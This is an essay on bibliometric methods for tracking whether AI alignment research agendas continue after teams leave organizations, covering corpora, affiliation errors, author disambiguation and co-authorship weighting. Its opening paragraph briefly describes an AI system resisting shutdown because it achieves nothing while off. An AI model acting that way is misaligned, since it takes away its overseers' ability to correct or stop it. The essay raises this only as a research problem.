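# Bibliometric Methods for Tracking Alignment Research Agendas Across Organizations

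## What it means for a research agenda to continue after its team leaves

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. One standing problem is that human values are complex and depend on context, so a small error in specifying them for a machine could have very bad results. Another is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it achieves nothing while it is off. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the third edition of an annual survey of the field, lists both as core problems.

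Much alignment research happens inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the public learns of it largely through preprints, which are papers posted free online before or instead of formal peer review. A preprint has a date, a title, a list of authors with their employers, and a list of references. Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of such records. Its methods include counting papers and citations, mapping who writes together, and tracing which papers cite which. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), these methods describe the social organization of AI research well, but do less well with the content of research and how it changes over time.

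Whether a research agenda continues after its team breaks up depends on the content and timing of later work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups in July 2026 as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted that nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. An organization chart can show whether a team exists, but not whether its work continues.

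When the people leave the company altogether, as leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team did in May 2024, outsiders want to know whether the research stopped, stayed, moved or split. A *research agenda* is a problem, an approach to it and a planned series of studies, pursued over several papers. The *origin organization* is the one the team left, and a *destination organization* is any that its members joined. In practice, agendas can be loosely defined. The survey's *Methodology* page describes an agenda as an abstraction "spanning multiple papers and organisations", held together by similar methods, similar aims or ties among leaders and collaborators. It places Anthropic's Circuits work, a tightly coordinated effort to reverse-engineer what happens inside AI models, at one extreme and "iterative alignment", which is enormous and has no leader, at the other. A team can take an agenda like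 Circuits with it when it leaves, but it is hard to see what that would mean for iterative alignment.

### Five places an agenda can end up

| Outcome | What happened after the departure |
|---|---|
| Origin only | Colleagues who stayed, or their replacements, carry the agenda on; those who left do other work |
| Destination only | Those who left resume the agenda; the origin drops it |
| Both | The origin and a destination each pursue it, perhaps in diverging versions |
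| Neither | Nobody at the origin or a destination pursues it |
| Taken up by outsiders | People who never belonged to the team pursue it somewhere else |

Outsiders can take up an agenda whether or not it continues at the original organization or the team's new one, so an analyst may have to record their work alongside one of the first four outcomes. If the team splits up among several employers, the analyst needs to check each one.

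"Neither" is the hardest outcome to establish, because it requires showing an absence of activity. The survey therefore keeps two lists. The first is for agendas and organizations that had no public output during the year but remain active in other ways. The second, the "Graveyard", is for those known to be inactive. A count of papers would have given zero for both lists, so the editors sorted most of the entries by writing to people involved and asking whether they had missed anything.

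### Three meanings of continuity

Saying that an agenda "continued" can mean that the same people still work together, that somebody still studies the same problem, or that later work builds on the earlier results. In a settled research group these are usually all true, but after people leave, one can be true without the others.

Suppose five researchers at a company called Alder write four papers on training one AI model to find mistakes in another model's answers. On March 1, 2024, three of them leave for a start-up called Birch, where over the next two years they publish five papers together on a new subject, detecting deception from a model's internal activity. Alder hires two newcomers, who return to the mistake-finding problem with a method not based on the four papers. Meanwhile, a laboratory at Cedar University uses the original training method to catch errors in radiology reports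 written by doctors.

The agenda went to Birch if you follow the people, to Alder if you follow the problem, and to Cedar if you follow the results. All three are correct readings of the record. A headline saying that the team's work continues at Birch would be wrong about the work, because only the team moved there.

Something similar has happened on a large scale in biomedicine. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow fields in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died with similar fields whose leading scientist lived. Papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by people who had never written with the scientist rose by 8.6 percent. The newcomers worked on mainstream topics in the field, but most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the dead scientist's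 work. These percentages should not be applied to AI, because a departing team, unlike a dead scientist, can set up a rival group. The paper also cautions against applying its findings to sciences that organize collaboration differently.

Whether a team is still "the same people" after a move is a matter of degree. *Dynamics of scientific collaboration networks due to academic migrations* (2021), a preliminary study of researchers who changed institution, found that old collaborators typically made up about 20 percent of a researcher's new network, which was on average larger than the one before the move. The study followed individuals, and a team that moves together would presumably keep more of its old ties. *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024) treats changes of collaborators, institution, research direction and team size as separate variables. It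 found that scientists who changed direction went on to publish slightly less and receive far fewer citations. A fall in citations after a move may therefore reflect a new subject, and is weak evidence by itself of whether the team is still together.

### What an analyst has to decide before counting

*Seed papers* are the papers an analyst uses to define the agenda as it stood before the team left. Most of the later analysis depends on them. Laudel (2003), in *Study the brain drain*, tested whether bibliometrics could detect countries losing their best scientists. This required marking out a specialty, identifying its elite, and tracking their moves. Marking out the specialty was the crucial difficulty.

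The 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues used a rule to define a scientist's fields. They took every paper from the last five years of the scientist's life on which the scientist was the last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. Software then built a small field around each paper by matching subject terms and the words of titles and abstracts. For the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, the rule yields twelve seed papers, one of which had 72 related articles. The fields overlapped little, and half of all pairs belonging to the same scientist had no article in common.

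Defining an alignment agenda as "whatever the team leader published lately" is risky because a leader's recent papers may belong to several agendas. If the analyst pools them, continued work on one agenda can hide the end of another. The analyst also has to choose the seed papers before looking at later work, because seed papers picked for their resemblance to that work will always show continuity.

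The *roster* is the list of people the analyst counts as members of the team on the departure date. Whom it includes can determine whether the team appears to have left. Around the end of 2020, a group of staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. OpenAI's main alignment group at the time, apart from the people doing interpretability (research into the inner workings of models), was the seven-member Reflection team. None of the seven left for Anthropic in the split, so a roster limited to that team shows no departures. But Dario Amodei, who had built several of OpenAI's safety teams before becoming vice president of research, and Chris Olah, the head of interpretability, both left for Anthropic. Including managers and neighboring teams in the roster can therefore make the same months look like a mass departure.

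The *departure date* separates the "before" period from the "after" period. A single date suits a team that resigns together, but teams usually don't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, about 16 remained. The others had left one at a time, and he said "it's not been like a coordinated thing." This is one former employee's estimate, but if it is roughly right, no single day that year cleanly separates the team's work into before and after. An analyst can use the day the leader left, but then anything that earlier leavers had already published at their new employers falls in the "before" period. Giving each person a separate date is more accurate but takes more work.

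Laudel dated researchers' moves using the addresses in publication databases. This takes little work, but it loses track of scientists who stop publishing. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, instead used CVs, biographical sketches and obituaries for 9,483 elite life scientists, of whom 2,894 had moved between academic institutions. They excluded people who moved twice in quick succession, because such people have no single origin and destination. They also excluded scientists who left for industry and counted only moves of at least fifty miles. These rules made sense for professors of medicine, but the distance rule would exclude a move from OpenAI to Anthropic, since both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco. A study of alignment teams therefore has to define origin and destination by employer.

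The analyst then chooses a *window*, the period before and after the departure date in which to look for papers. In the 2019 study of scientists' deaths, every field had at least three years of publications after the death. The effects grew year by year, and the outsiders' gains took five years to fully offset the former collaborators' losses. A window ending one year after the death would have captured mostly the losses.

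A long window creates its own problems in alignment. The field is growing by around 20 percent a year, according to an estimate on the survey's *Methodology* page, so an agenda that yields a steady ten papers a year loses nearly a third of its share of the field in two years, even if no one abandons it. The survey's categories also change. For the 2025 edition, the editors replaced the top-level division used in 2024, split some agendas and merged others.

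### Papers that arrive late

*Publication lag* is the time between doing the work and making it public. Analysts who ignore it will wrongly count a paper that a team finished before leaving but posted afterward as evidence that the agenda continued.

In a second version of the Alder and Birch example, the three researchers who left keep working on mistake-finding. The team posted four papers on the subject in the year before the departure on March 1, 2024, and the three researchers post three more in the year after, listing Birch as their affiliation. Two of those three papers report experiments that the team completed at Alder in January and February and wrote up that spring. Only one describes work begun at Birch. Counting papers by posting date makes the agenda look nearly as active after the departure as before, but counting them by when the researchers did the work gives six papers before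 and one after.

The employers listed on a paper do not establish where the work was done, since authors often list their employer on the day of posting. A footnote sometimes states that an author did the work elsewhere, and the age of the AI models used in the experiments can help estimate when it was done.

The usual remedy is to start the "after" window some months after the departure. A six-month delay would exclude both leftover papers in the example, if the team posted them in April and June, but it would also exclude any quick new work at the destination. Lag can also make an agenda look as if it has ended, because a team that has to hire people and obtain computing power may publish nothing for a while. In their 2012 study of moving scientists, Azoulay and colleagues counted a summer move as taking effect the following year, reasoning that life scientists have to move entire laboratories.

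Alignment researchers have less equipment to move, but there seems to be no good measurement of the lag before their work is published. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* is an outsider's count of three companies' publications. In the discussion under it, a participant who had never worked at a lab guessed that successful results come out after about six months. Another replied that the labs rarely publish work that improves their frontier models at all. Given so little evidence, it is sensible to run the count with lags of zero, six and twelve months, and to distrust any conclusion that changes with the lag.

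### Who wants to know

Funders have asked versions of this question for decades. Governments that pay for research want to know whether they keep the benefits, and Laudel's study was prompted by a fear of losing scientists abroad. A foundation that supports alignment research has a more practical choice to make about which agendas to fund. If a company dropped an agenda and nobody picked it up, a grant might revive it. If the agenda moved intact to a well-funded laboratory, the money can do more elsewhere.

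Whether an agenda continues after its team leaves matters to outside monitors because they grade companies on what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, and one of its 37 indicators tracks whether a company publishes research relevant to extreme risks. For that indicator, the institute uses AI Lab Watch, a tracker by Zach Stein-Perlman, and adds newer papers. The institute acknowledges that relying on public information makes it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy. The index also grades each company as a whole, so a developer could lose one line of research entirely and keep its grade by publishing another.

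Researchers choosing an employer have the most personal stake in whether an agenda continues, since a job offer to work on a problem is worth less if the people who understood it have left. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists helping new researchers learn their options as one of its purposes.

No study seems to have followed alignment teams from one employer to the next and measured what became of their agendas. The nearest work maps the field at a given time. For instance, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing collection of AI safety papers with work from 35 labs and a number of individual authors. Basic measurement of how alignment researchers work is only starting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes sampling at least 30 alignment papers and checking them for five markers of research practice, following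 a pilot of ten papers.

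## Publication counts: which papers are included and which are missed

The most direct test of whether an agenda survived a departure is to count its papers before and after. The count depends on the *corpus*, the set of documents the analyst collects. Building a corpus means choosing sources, searching them, removing duplicates (the same paper often exists as a preprint and as a conference version), deciding which documents are relevant, and assigning each to an organization. Papers go missing at every step. This does little harm if the rate of loss is the same before and after the departure, but a difference in rates can make the count show a break in the agenda that never happened.

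### Where analysts find papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined what kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wrote a program to search arXiv, a free preprint server where most AI papers appear, for papers whose titles contained particular safety terms and whose first author listed one of the three companies as an employer. They also went through the posts on the companies' websites by hand. They then judged each paper's relevance and kept 80.

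Both searches miss papers. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team checked the data and said that about half of the team's papers from the period were missing. One of the researchers replied that most of these papers had none of the search terms in their titles and weren't linked on the company's website. The researchers left them out because adding papers for only one company would have made its list inconsistent with the others. That makes sense for comparing companies, but someone following a single team should add every paper they can find, provided they search equally hard for papers from before and after the departure.

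Conference papers can be counted without search terms because the list of accepted papers is complete. A 2026 tracker used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. It classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. Proceedings leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work, and this affects some subjects more than others. The tracker includes 657 papers on interpretability, but only nine on control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. A conference count would therefore barely change if a team working on control doubled its output or stopped altogether.

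*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) covers 707 arXiv papers, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated discussion site for researchers), 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, and 372 full-length manuscripts from outside arXiv, as well as books, wikis and transcripts of talks. Theoretical work tended to appear on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. Counting only arXiv papers would therefore make a team's output seem to rise when the team moved from theory to experiments, even if it was working at the same pace.

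Open databases can miss many or even all of an organization's papers. OpenAlex, a free catalog of more than 500 million scholarly works, links papers to authors and authors to institutions, so analysts can search it by employer. When Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched it for papers by five AI companies and six American universities for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they found none from Anthropic. They filled the gap by scraping the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI and adding the data that Delaney and colleagues had collected for those two companies. The finished corpus had 62 Anthropic papers on generative AI, after an adjustment for co-authors from elsewhere. ETO's *Anthropic*, a profile page from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, lists only nine AI articles by the company's researchers between 2014 and 2024, four of them on safety. An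 analyst who relied on that profile might conclude that people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic had nearly stopped publishing.

Even after patching, Strauss and colleagues' corpus seems to be missing OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. The corpus does include an earlier version under a different title, but with no citations attached. Anyone using the corpus to follow OpenAI's alignment work would miss one of its best-known results.

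Papers can also be found through their references. The builder of another database of safety papers started from about 350 known papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had a language model read those most likely to be relevant. This method can find a relevant paper whatever its title, but it favors papers that resemble the starting list and does poorly with research outside the usual citation records. When the builder first showed the database to readers, it held nothing from Distill, an online journal, and lacked two papers from the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. Chris Olah's group published its Circuits papers in Distill while it was at OpenAI, so a study of the group's move to Anthropic based on this database would have missed most of the period before the move.

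### Deciding which papers are relevant

How broadly an analyst defines safety research can change the total by orders of magnitude. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. ETO trained a classifier on a deliberately broad definition and ran it over hundreds of millions of articles, and it warns that the classifier produces false positives. The conference tracker has 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023. Much of the difference is because the tracker covers three conferences instead of the whole literature, but the definition matters too, and nobody can say how much of a given agenda either total contains.

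Strauss and colleagues filtered in stages. They began with 9,439 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They then kept those containing at least one of a list of words that included "safety" and "alignment" but also "control", "testing" and "evaluation", which removed about half. Finally a language model checked the remainder and rejected about two-thirds, leaving 1,178. Both word lists can hide an agenda. A paper on aligning game-playing agents might never mention a language model, so it would fail at the start, however relevant it was. A team that left a company to apply its old approach to a new kind of system could disappear from such a corpus without having changed its agenda at all. (Researchers also rename agendas, a problem for text analysis.)

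Field-wide studies need automatic filters because they cover thousands of papers. A team of ten people rarely writes more than a few dozen in the relevant years, so an analyst can read them all. Hiding the dates, authors and employers first helps, because an analyst who already suspects that the agenda was abandoned can easily dismiss borderline papers from the later period as irrelevant.

### Assigning papers to organizations

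Researchers use several rules to assign papers to organizations. Delaney and colleagues assigned a paper to a company if the first author worked there or the company published it on its own website. Others credit every organization on the author list. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The conference tracker was meant to assign each paper to the organization that led the work.

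The choice of rule can decide the answer. Suppose that the three researchers who moved from Alder to Birch keep collaborating with old colleagues, and that four papers on their agenda appear in the following year:

| Paper | First author's employer | Authors at Alder | Authors at Birch | Authors at Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birch | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Birch | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Cedar | 0 | 1 | 4 |
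| 4 | Alder | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the analyst counts papers by first author, Birch has two and Alder has one, so the agenda seems to have moved to Birch. If a paper counts for every company with an author on it, each company has three. If the analyst divides each paper between companies by their share of its authors, Alder has 0.4 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.15 papers and Birch has 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.05, so the agenda seems mostly to have stayed at Alder.

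Real counts shift about as much. In the conference tracker, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107. It ranked third by papers led, behind MATS, a training program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. OpenAI and Anthropic had authors on 74 and 51 papers, respectively. People at companies often mentor or co-author work that somebody else leads, and they may continue to do so after they leave. Counting only led papers credits this work to the student's program.

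The tracker's builders applied the stricter rule unevenly, naming universities and nonprofits as leaders more readily than companies. They noted that this credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. They also estimated that they missed around 10 percent of affiliations, partly because mentors are sometimes credited deep in an appendix.

Publication counts need a rule for authors who list two employers. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to a single institution and gave preference to the eleven in their study, so a researcher who listed both a large company and a new start-up would count for the company. That rule does no harm in a comparison of large institutions, but in a study of departures it would keep crediting the original organization for people who are leaving.

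Organizations also change their boundaries. In April 2023 Google merged its Google Brain group with DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues left Brain out before the merger and included it afterward, so a Brain researcher who did the same work throughout would enter the count only after the merger. Strauss and colleagues avoided the resulting jump in the count by combining Google and DeepMind for the whole period. OpenAlex says its records link laboratories to their parent organizations, so an analyst can count a unit alone or as part of its parent. Either way, it is important to count the unit the same way before and after a merger.

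Papers from small organizations are the hardest to match to the right institution. OpenAlex has to convert the affiliations that authors type into standard names, and it has found almost 200,000 different versions for the University of British Columbia alone. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports precision (the share of links that are correct) above 98 percent and recall (the share of true links that it finds) above 90 percent for most academic institutions. Results are worse for companies and small institutes, especially those with short names or no entry in the registry that OpenAlex uses. For example, a company named Optical Sciences received papers that belonged to a center of the same name at the University of Arizona. A start-up that departing researchers have just founded is small and may not be in the registry, while their old university or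 company has been there for years. When OpenAlex misses the start-up's papers, an agenda that moved with the researchers looks as if it ended.

Institution searches can also miss papers with long author lists. Fattori (2026), in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, reported that an institution search in OpenAlex covers only the first 100 authors of each paper. Fattori's example was a physics paper with 337 authors, which did not appear in a search for the Amsterdam university where one of the later authors worked. Papers describing large AI models can also have hundreds of authors, and if the list is alphabetical, the search is more likely to miss people whose names come late in the alphabet. Downloading each paper's full record and filtering it locally solves the problem.

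### False breaks

The clearest false drop in alignment publications is in Kirchner and colleagues' count of arXiv papers, which fell sharply after 2019 while posts on the Alignment Forum kept rising. They suspected that they had missed recent work, because they had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and extended it by hand, adding new papers cautiously.

To test this, they trained a classifier to separate the alignment papers they already had from 1,679 other papers cited by those papers. They scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75 percent. This added 4,621 papers to the original 707, and the publication count now rose as steeply as the Forum's instead of falling.

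The fall was an artifact of data collection, but the corrected curve may overstate the rise. In tests on papers held back from training, the classifier ranked a random alignment paper above a random cited one about three times in four. A filter that errs this often lets in more non-alignment papers as the section it searches grows, and that section was growing fast.

A programming mistake can have the same effect as an incomplete bibliography. Delaney and colleagues first counted 61 papers, then found that faulty code had excluded relevant ones from arXiv, and issued a corrected count of 80. IAPS, the think tank that published the study, still summarizes the first version on its page *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. That page lists three research approaches on which the companies had published nothing, while the corrected version lists two, so the coding error had made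 one approach look absent. Such errors are especially serious when tracking whether an agenda has continued, because a zero may be read as the end of the agenda.

A count can miss work that an organization publishes on a web page the count doesn't cover. Finke's January 2026 count of company publications used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, and Finke then estimated how the safety share of each company's publications had changed over time. Anthropic's share fell steadily. A reader pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not collected, and gave fifteen examples of posts found only there. Finke agreed that the count needed a second version. Anthropic's share might still fall with those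 posts included, since the part of the company that builds products has also been posting more. But we can't tell from Finke's figures whether a company is doing less safety research or has opened a second blog for it.

A database's coverage of affiliations can also change over time. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles published since 2018. In a September 2025 copy of the database, 95 percent of articles from 2023 had an institution attached, but only 61 percent of those from 2025 did. In the rebuilt version that OpenAlex released that November, the figures were 84 and 54 percent. Some publishers do not supply affiliations to the registry that OpenAlex draws on, and the rebuild seems to have caused additional technical problems. Author data did not decline in the same way, so searches by author would have been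 less affected than searches by employer. Jahn studied journal articles, and the losses may be different for preprints, which are more important in AI.

Lost institution links can also be restored. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reported restoring them for about 20 million works. If an analyst ran the "before" search in January 2026 and the "after" search that autumn, the restored links could account for some of the difference in counts.

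Jahn's finding raises a question about one result from Strauss and colleagues. In their data, publications on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons, which is plausible. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no such motive, while the number of papers accepted at the three big conferences rose from 6,619 to 8,905. Less complete affiliation data or slow indexing of recent papers could produce a decline this broad. DeepMind may also have published less, in addition to the general loss of data.

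Finally, a publisher's rule change can look like a team's decision. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Alignment teams sometimes lay out an agenda in such papers. If a team left its organization in late 2025 and its members posted fewer of them afterward, the new rule alone might explain the drop.

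### Checks before believing a break

An apparent break in output is evidence about the agenda only after the analyst has compared coverage on both sides of the departure date. The following checks catch most of the faults above:

1. Run the searches for both periods on the same day, with the same code, against the same copy of the database, and keep that copy.
2. Search for each person on the roster by name, as well as searching for the organizations.
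3. List every place where the origin and destination publish, with the dates on which each site opened or closed, and note any changes in submission rules.
4. Look up how the corpus treats mergers, subsidiaries and new companies, and apply one rule to the whole period.
5. Count under at least two rules for assigning papers. If the conclusion changes, report both results.
6. Compare the team with groups that the departure could not have affected. If universities in the same corpus show the same fall, suspect the corpus.
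7. Leave out incomplete periods. The conference tracker's 2026 figures, for example, cover ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS, so a team that favors NeurIPS would seem to have gone quiet.
8. Measure coverage in each period against a list of papers from somewhere else.

The last check can also correct a count. Suppose a corpus holds 18 papers by a team from the two years before its departure and nine from the two years after, so output seems to have halved. The analyst visits the personal web pages of a few members. The pages list ten papers from the earlier period, nine of which are in the corpus, and ten from the later period, five of which are. Coverage was thus about 90 percent before and 50 percent after. Dividing each count by its coverage gives 18 / 0.9 = 20 papers before and 9 / 0.5 = 18 after, a drop of about 10 percent instead of 50.

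The correction is rough because the check used so few papers. If the corpus had contained six of the later ten, the estimate would be 15 instead of 18. The correction also assumes that the papers on personal pages are typical of the team's work. People who keep their pages up to date may well be the ones whose papers are easiest to find, in which case true coverage is lower than the test result.

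## Author lists: who moved, who stayed and who did the work

An organization's paper count can stay steady even if its authors change completely. If Alder publishes as much on mistake-finding after the departure as before, the new papers may come from colleagues who stayed, from newcomers, or from people who left and are still finishing old projects. To tell these apart, an analyst needs a roster, each person's employer at each date, and some idea of how much each person contributed. Author lists provide a first version of all three, but this version needs a lot of correction.

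### Building the roster

The obvious starting list is everyone who signed a seed paper, but some names need to be removed and others added. The list includes interns, university collaborators and people from neighboring teams who ran a single experiment. It leaves out people who joined a few months before the departure, engineers who built tools but never signed a paper, and managers who do not put their names on their staff's work.

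Analysts can correct many of these errors with public profiles. Companies' old team pages often survive in web archives, and researchers keep personal sites and LinkedIn pages. Many also enter their employment history on OpenReview, which the main machine-learning conferences use for peer review. For each person, the analyst records every form of the name that appears on papers, the role, the dates of joining and leaving, the next employer, and the source of each fact. If a profile and a paper imply different dates for a job change, the profile is usually more accurate, because papers appear late.

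Profiles are also biased, because people who take a new job tend to announce it, people who stay have little reason to update anything, and people who leave research may delete the page. Somebody who stays but stops publishing therefore looks much like somebody who left for a company that publishes nothing. Marking such people "unknown" is better than guessing. If four people on a roster of ten moved to the destination, three stayed and three are unknown, then between 40 and 70 percent moved, and the analyst should report that range.

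### People who share a name

The algorithms that databases use to match papers to people make two kinds of mistakes. *Splitting* scatters one person's papers over several profiles, so a researcher seems to have slowed down or stopped publishing. *Lumping* puts several people's papers into one profile, so a researcher seems to work on unrelated subjects with people they have never met.

Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, measured both errors in OpenAlex and in Dimensions, another large database. Porter checked them against publication records from 30 institutions, where researchers or colleagues acting for them had confirmed who wrote what. OpenAlex split 35.1 percent of the researchers Porter could match, and Dimensions split 19.6 percent. To estimate lumping, Porter counted author profiles that spanned more than 40 institutions, which is implausible for a single career.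 OpenAlex had 137,947 and Dimensions had 4,166.

Porter works for Digital Science, the company that makes Dimensions. The institutions' records can also draw on Dimensions but apparently not on OpenAlex, which may bias the comparison. But the count of 40-institution profiles doesn't use those records, and it shows a very large gap.

Splitting is especially harmful to studies of departures because it affects new papers. Porter took researchers whose profiles had been reliable and checked which profiles their papers from the following year were assigned to. OpenAlex gave the same person only 79 percent of the new works that Dimensions had credited to them, while Dimensions gave them 96 percent of the new works that OpenAlex had. Most of the works that OpenAlex failed to match were in profiles it had created in or after November 2025, and 93 percent of those profiles held three works or fewer.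 An analyst who searched only for the roster's known OpenAlex profiles might therefore miss about a fifth of the later papers and mistake the gap for a slowdown. The share missed may be higher for people who change jobs, since a move alters the pattern of work that the algorithm relies on, but Porter did not test this.

Lumping, or merging several people into one profile, is worst for common names. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) points to an OpenAlex profile for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications and a mixture of aliases and employers. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), which deals with Chinese names, notes that lumping inflates citation counts and distorts collaboration networks, while splitting dilutes a scholar's credit. Many AI researchers have Chinese names, so a roster can easily contain both errors.

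An analyst can check how much name-matching errors matter by building a roster under a loose rule and again under a strict one, and trusting the conclusions that hold under both. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built each network of scientists twice. Identifying people by surname and first initial merged namesakes, while using surname and all initials split anyone who signed inconsistently. For the biomedical database MEDLINE, the two rules gave 1,090,584 and 1,520,251 authors, and the true number presumably lay between them.

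More recent studies combine several clues to identify authors. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a map of transportation research, started from OpenAlex profiles and merged those that shared an ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. It used surname and first initial when nothing better was available. One researcher, Lijun Sun, had been split across five profiles. A later audit found 164 more possible splits, but repairing them all would have added at most 123 links to the network's 83,035.

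Errors that hardly affect a map of a whole field can ruin a study of one team. A team of six has 15 possible pairs of co-authors, and each person belongs to five of them. If the database splits one member's papers between two profiles, a third of the pairs can be missing from the record. An analyst can check six people by hand, comparing the papers listed under each person with that person's own publication list. If two profiles that supposedly belong to one person appear on the same paper, at least one of them contains somebody else's work.

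### Reading affiliations

A paper's affiliations and footnotes help to establish where each author worked. Authors follow different conventions, and the footnotes often contain more information than the affiliations.

| On the paper | Where the person did the work | Where the person worked when the paper appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation Birch, footnote "Work done while at Alder" | Alder | Birch |
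| Affiliation Alder, footnote "Now at Birch" | Alder | Birch |
| Affiliation Cedar, footnote "Work done during an internship at Alder" | Alder | Cedar |
| Affiliations Alder and Birch, no footnote | Unclear | Unclear |

The analyst needs to keep the last two columns separate. A paper with the first footnote is good evidence that its author moved to Birch, but not that Birch is pursuing the agenda. Databases usually record the affiliation but not the footnote, so someone has to open the papers. arXiv also keeps every version of a preprint, and if an author's affiliation changes between the first and second, the author probably moved between the two posting dates.

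Author profiles in databases are less reliable than the papers themselves. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the OpenAlex database, found that its profiles commonly list dozens of institutions, many of which the person never belonged to.

Researchers studying thousands of people cannot read every footnote, so they use rules to infer who moved. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, traced the careers of 60,701 AI researchers. For each year, they assigned a researcher to the institution on most of that person's papers, and broke ties by the order in which the paper listed the institutions. The majority rule keeps a summer internship or a visiting post from looking like a change of job. They also dropped anyone they could not observe for at least five years. About 8 percent of the remaining researchers had moved from academia to industry.

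This rule works less well when researchers move in the middle of a year. If a researcher posts three papers from Alder in the spring of 2024, moves to Birch in June and posts two more from there by December, the rule assigns all of 2024 to Alder, so the move seems to happen in 2025. If the researcher publishes nothing in 2025, the move never appears. The five-year minimum would exclude many alignment researchers, who tend to be early in their careers. The categories also cover only academia and industry, so a move from OpenAI to Anthropic would not be counted.

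A looser rule counts moves that never happened. *Where do scholars move?*, a post on the science-measurement blog Leiden Madtrics, counts researchers as mobile if they had more than one affiliation between 2015 and 2018. The post acknowledges that this includes people who held two positions at once and never moved. The result also depends on which institutions count. At the average university in the Leiden Ranking, a list of well-established universities, 22 percent of researchers were mobile if only other universities on the list counted, and 38 percent if all other organizations did, including hospitals and government laboratories. An alignment researcher who lists both a university and a fellowship program would count as mobile under the wider definition.

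### Co-authorship networks

In a *co-authorship network*, each person is a point, or node, and a line, or edge, joins any two people who have written a paper together. An *edge weight* is a number for the strength of the tie. The simplest weight is the number of joint papers, but it ignores how many other people are on each author list, and two people who wrote a paper with no one else probably know each other better than two people on a list of fifty.

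Newman divided each author's attention equally among their co-authors. On a paper with n authors, each person has n − 1 co-authors, so the paper adds 1/(n − 1) to the weight of the tie between each pair. Newman gives the example of two people who wrote three papers together, with four, two and three authors. Their tie has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6, or about 1.83.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a study of 200 AI safety papers by social science doctoral students, also describes its weights as Newman's. However, the formula it gives is 1/√(n − 1), and the square root makes a considerable difference. For a paper with ten authors:

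| | Newman's formula, 1/(n − 1) | 200-paper study, 1/√(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight added to each pair | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 1/3, or about 0.33 |
| Total added to each author's ties | 1 | 3 |
| Total over all 45 pairs | 5 | 15 |

Under Newman's formula, every co-authored paper adds exactly 1 to each author's total, however many authors it has. Under the square-root version, longer author lists add more, so a report with 100 authors adds almost 10 to each author's total, about as much as ten two-author papers. Neither weighting is wrong in itself, but the square root is a poor fit for studying departing teams. Colleagues whose only link is a company-wide report would seem to have close ties, which would then seem to break when one of them leaves.

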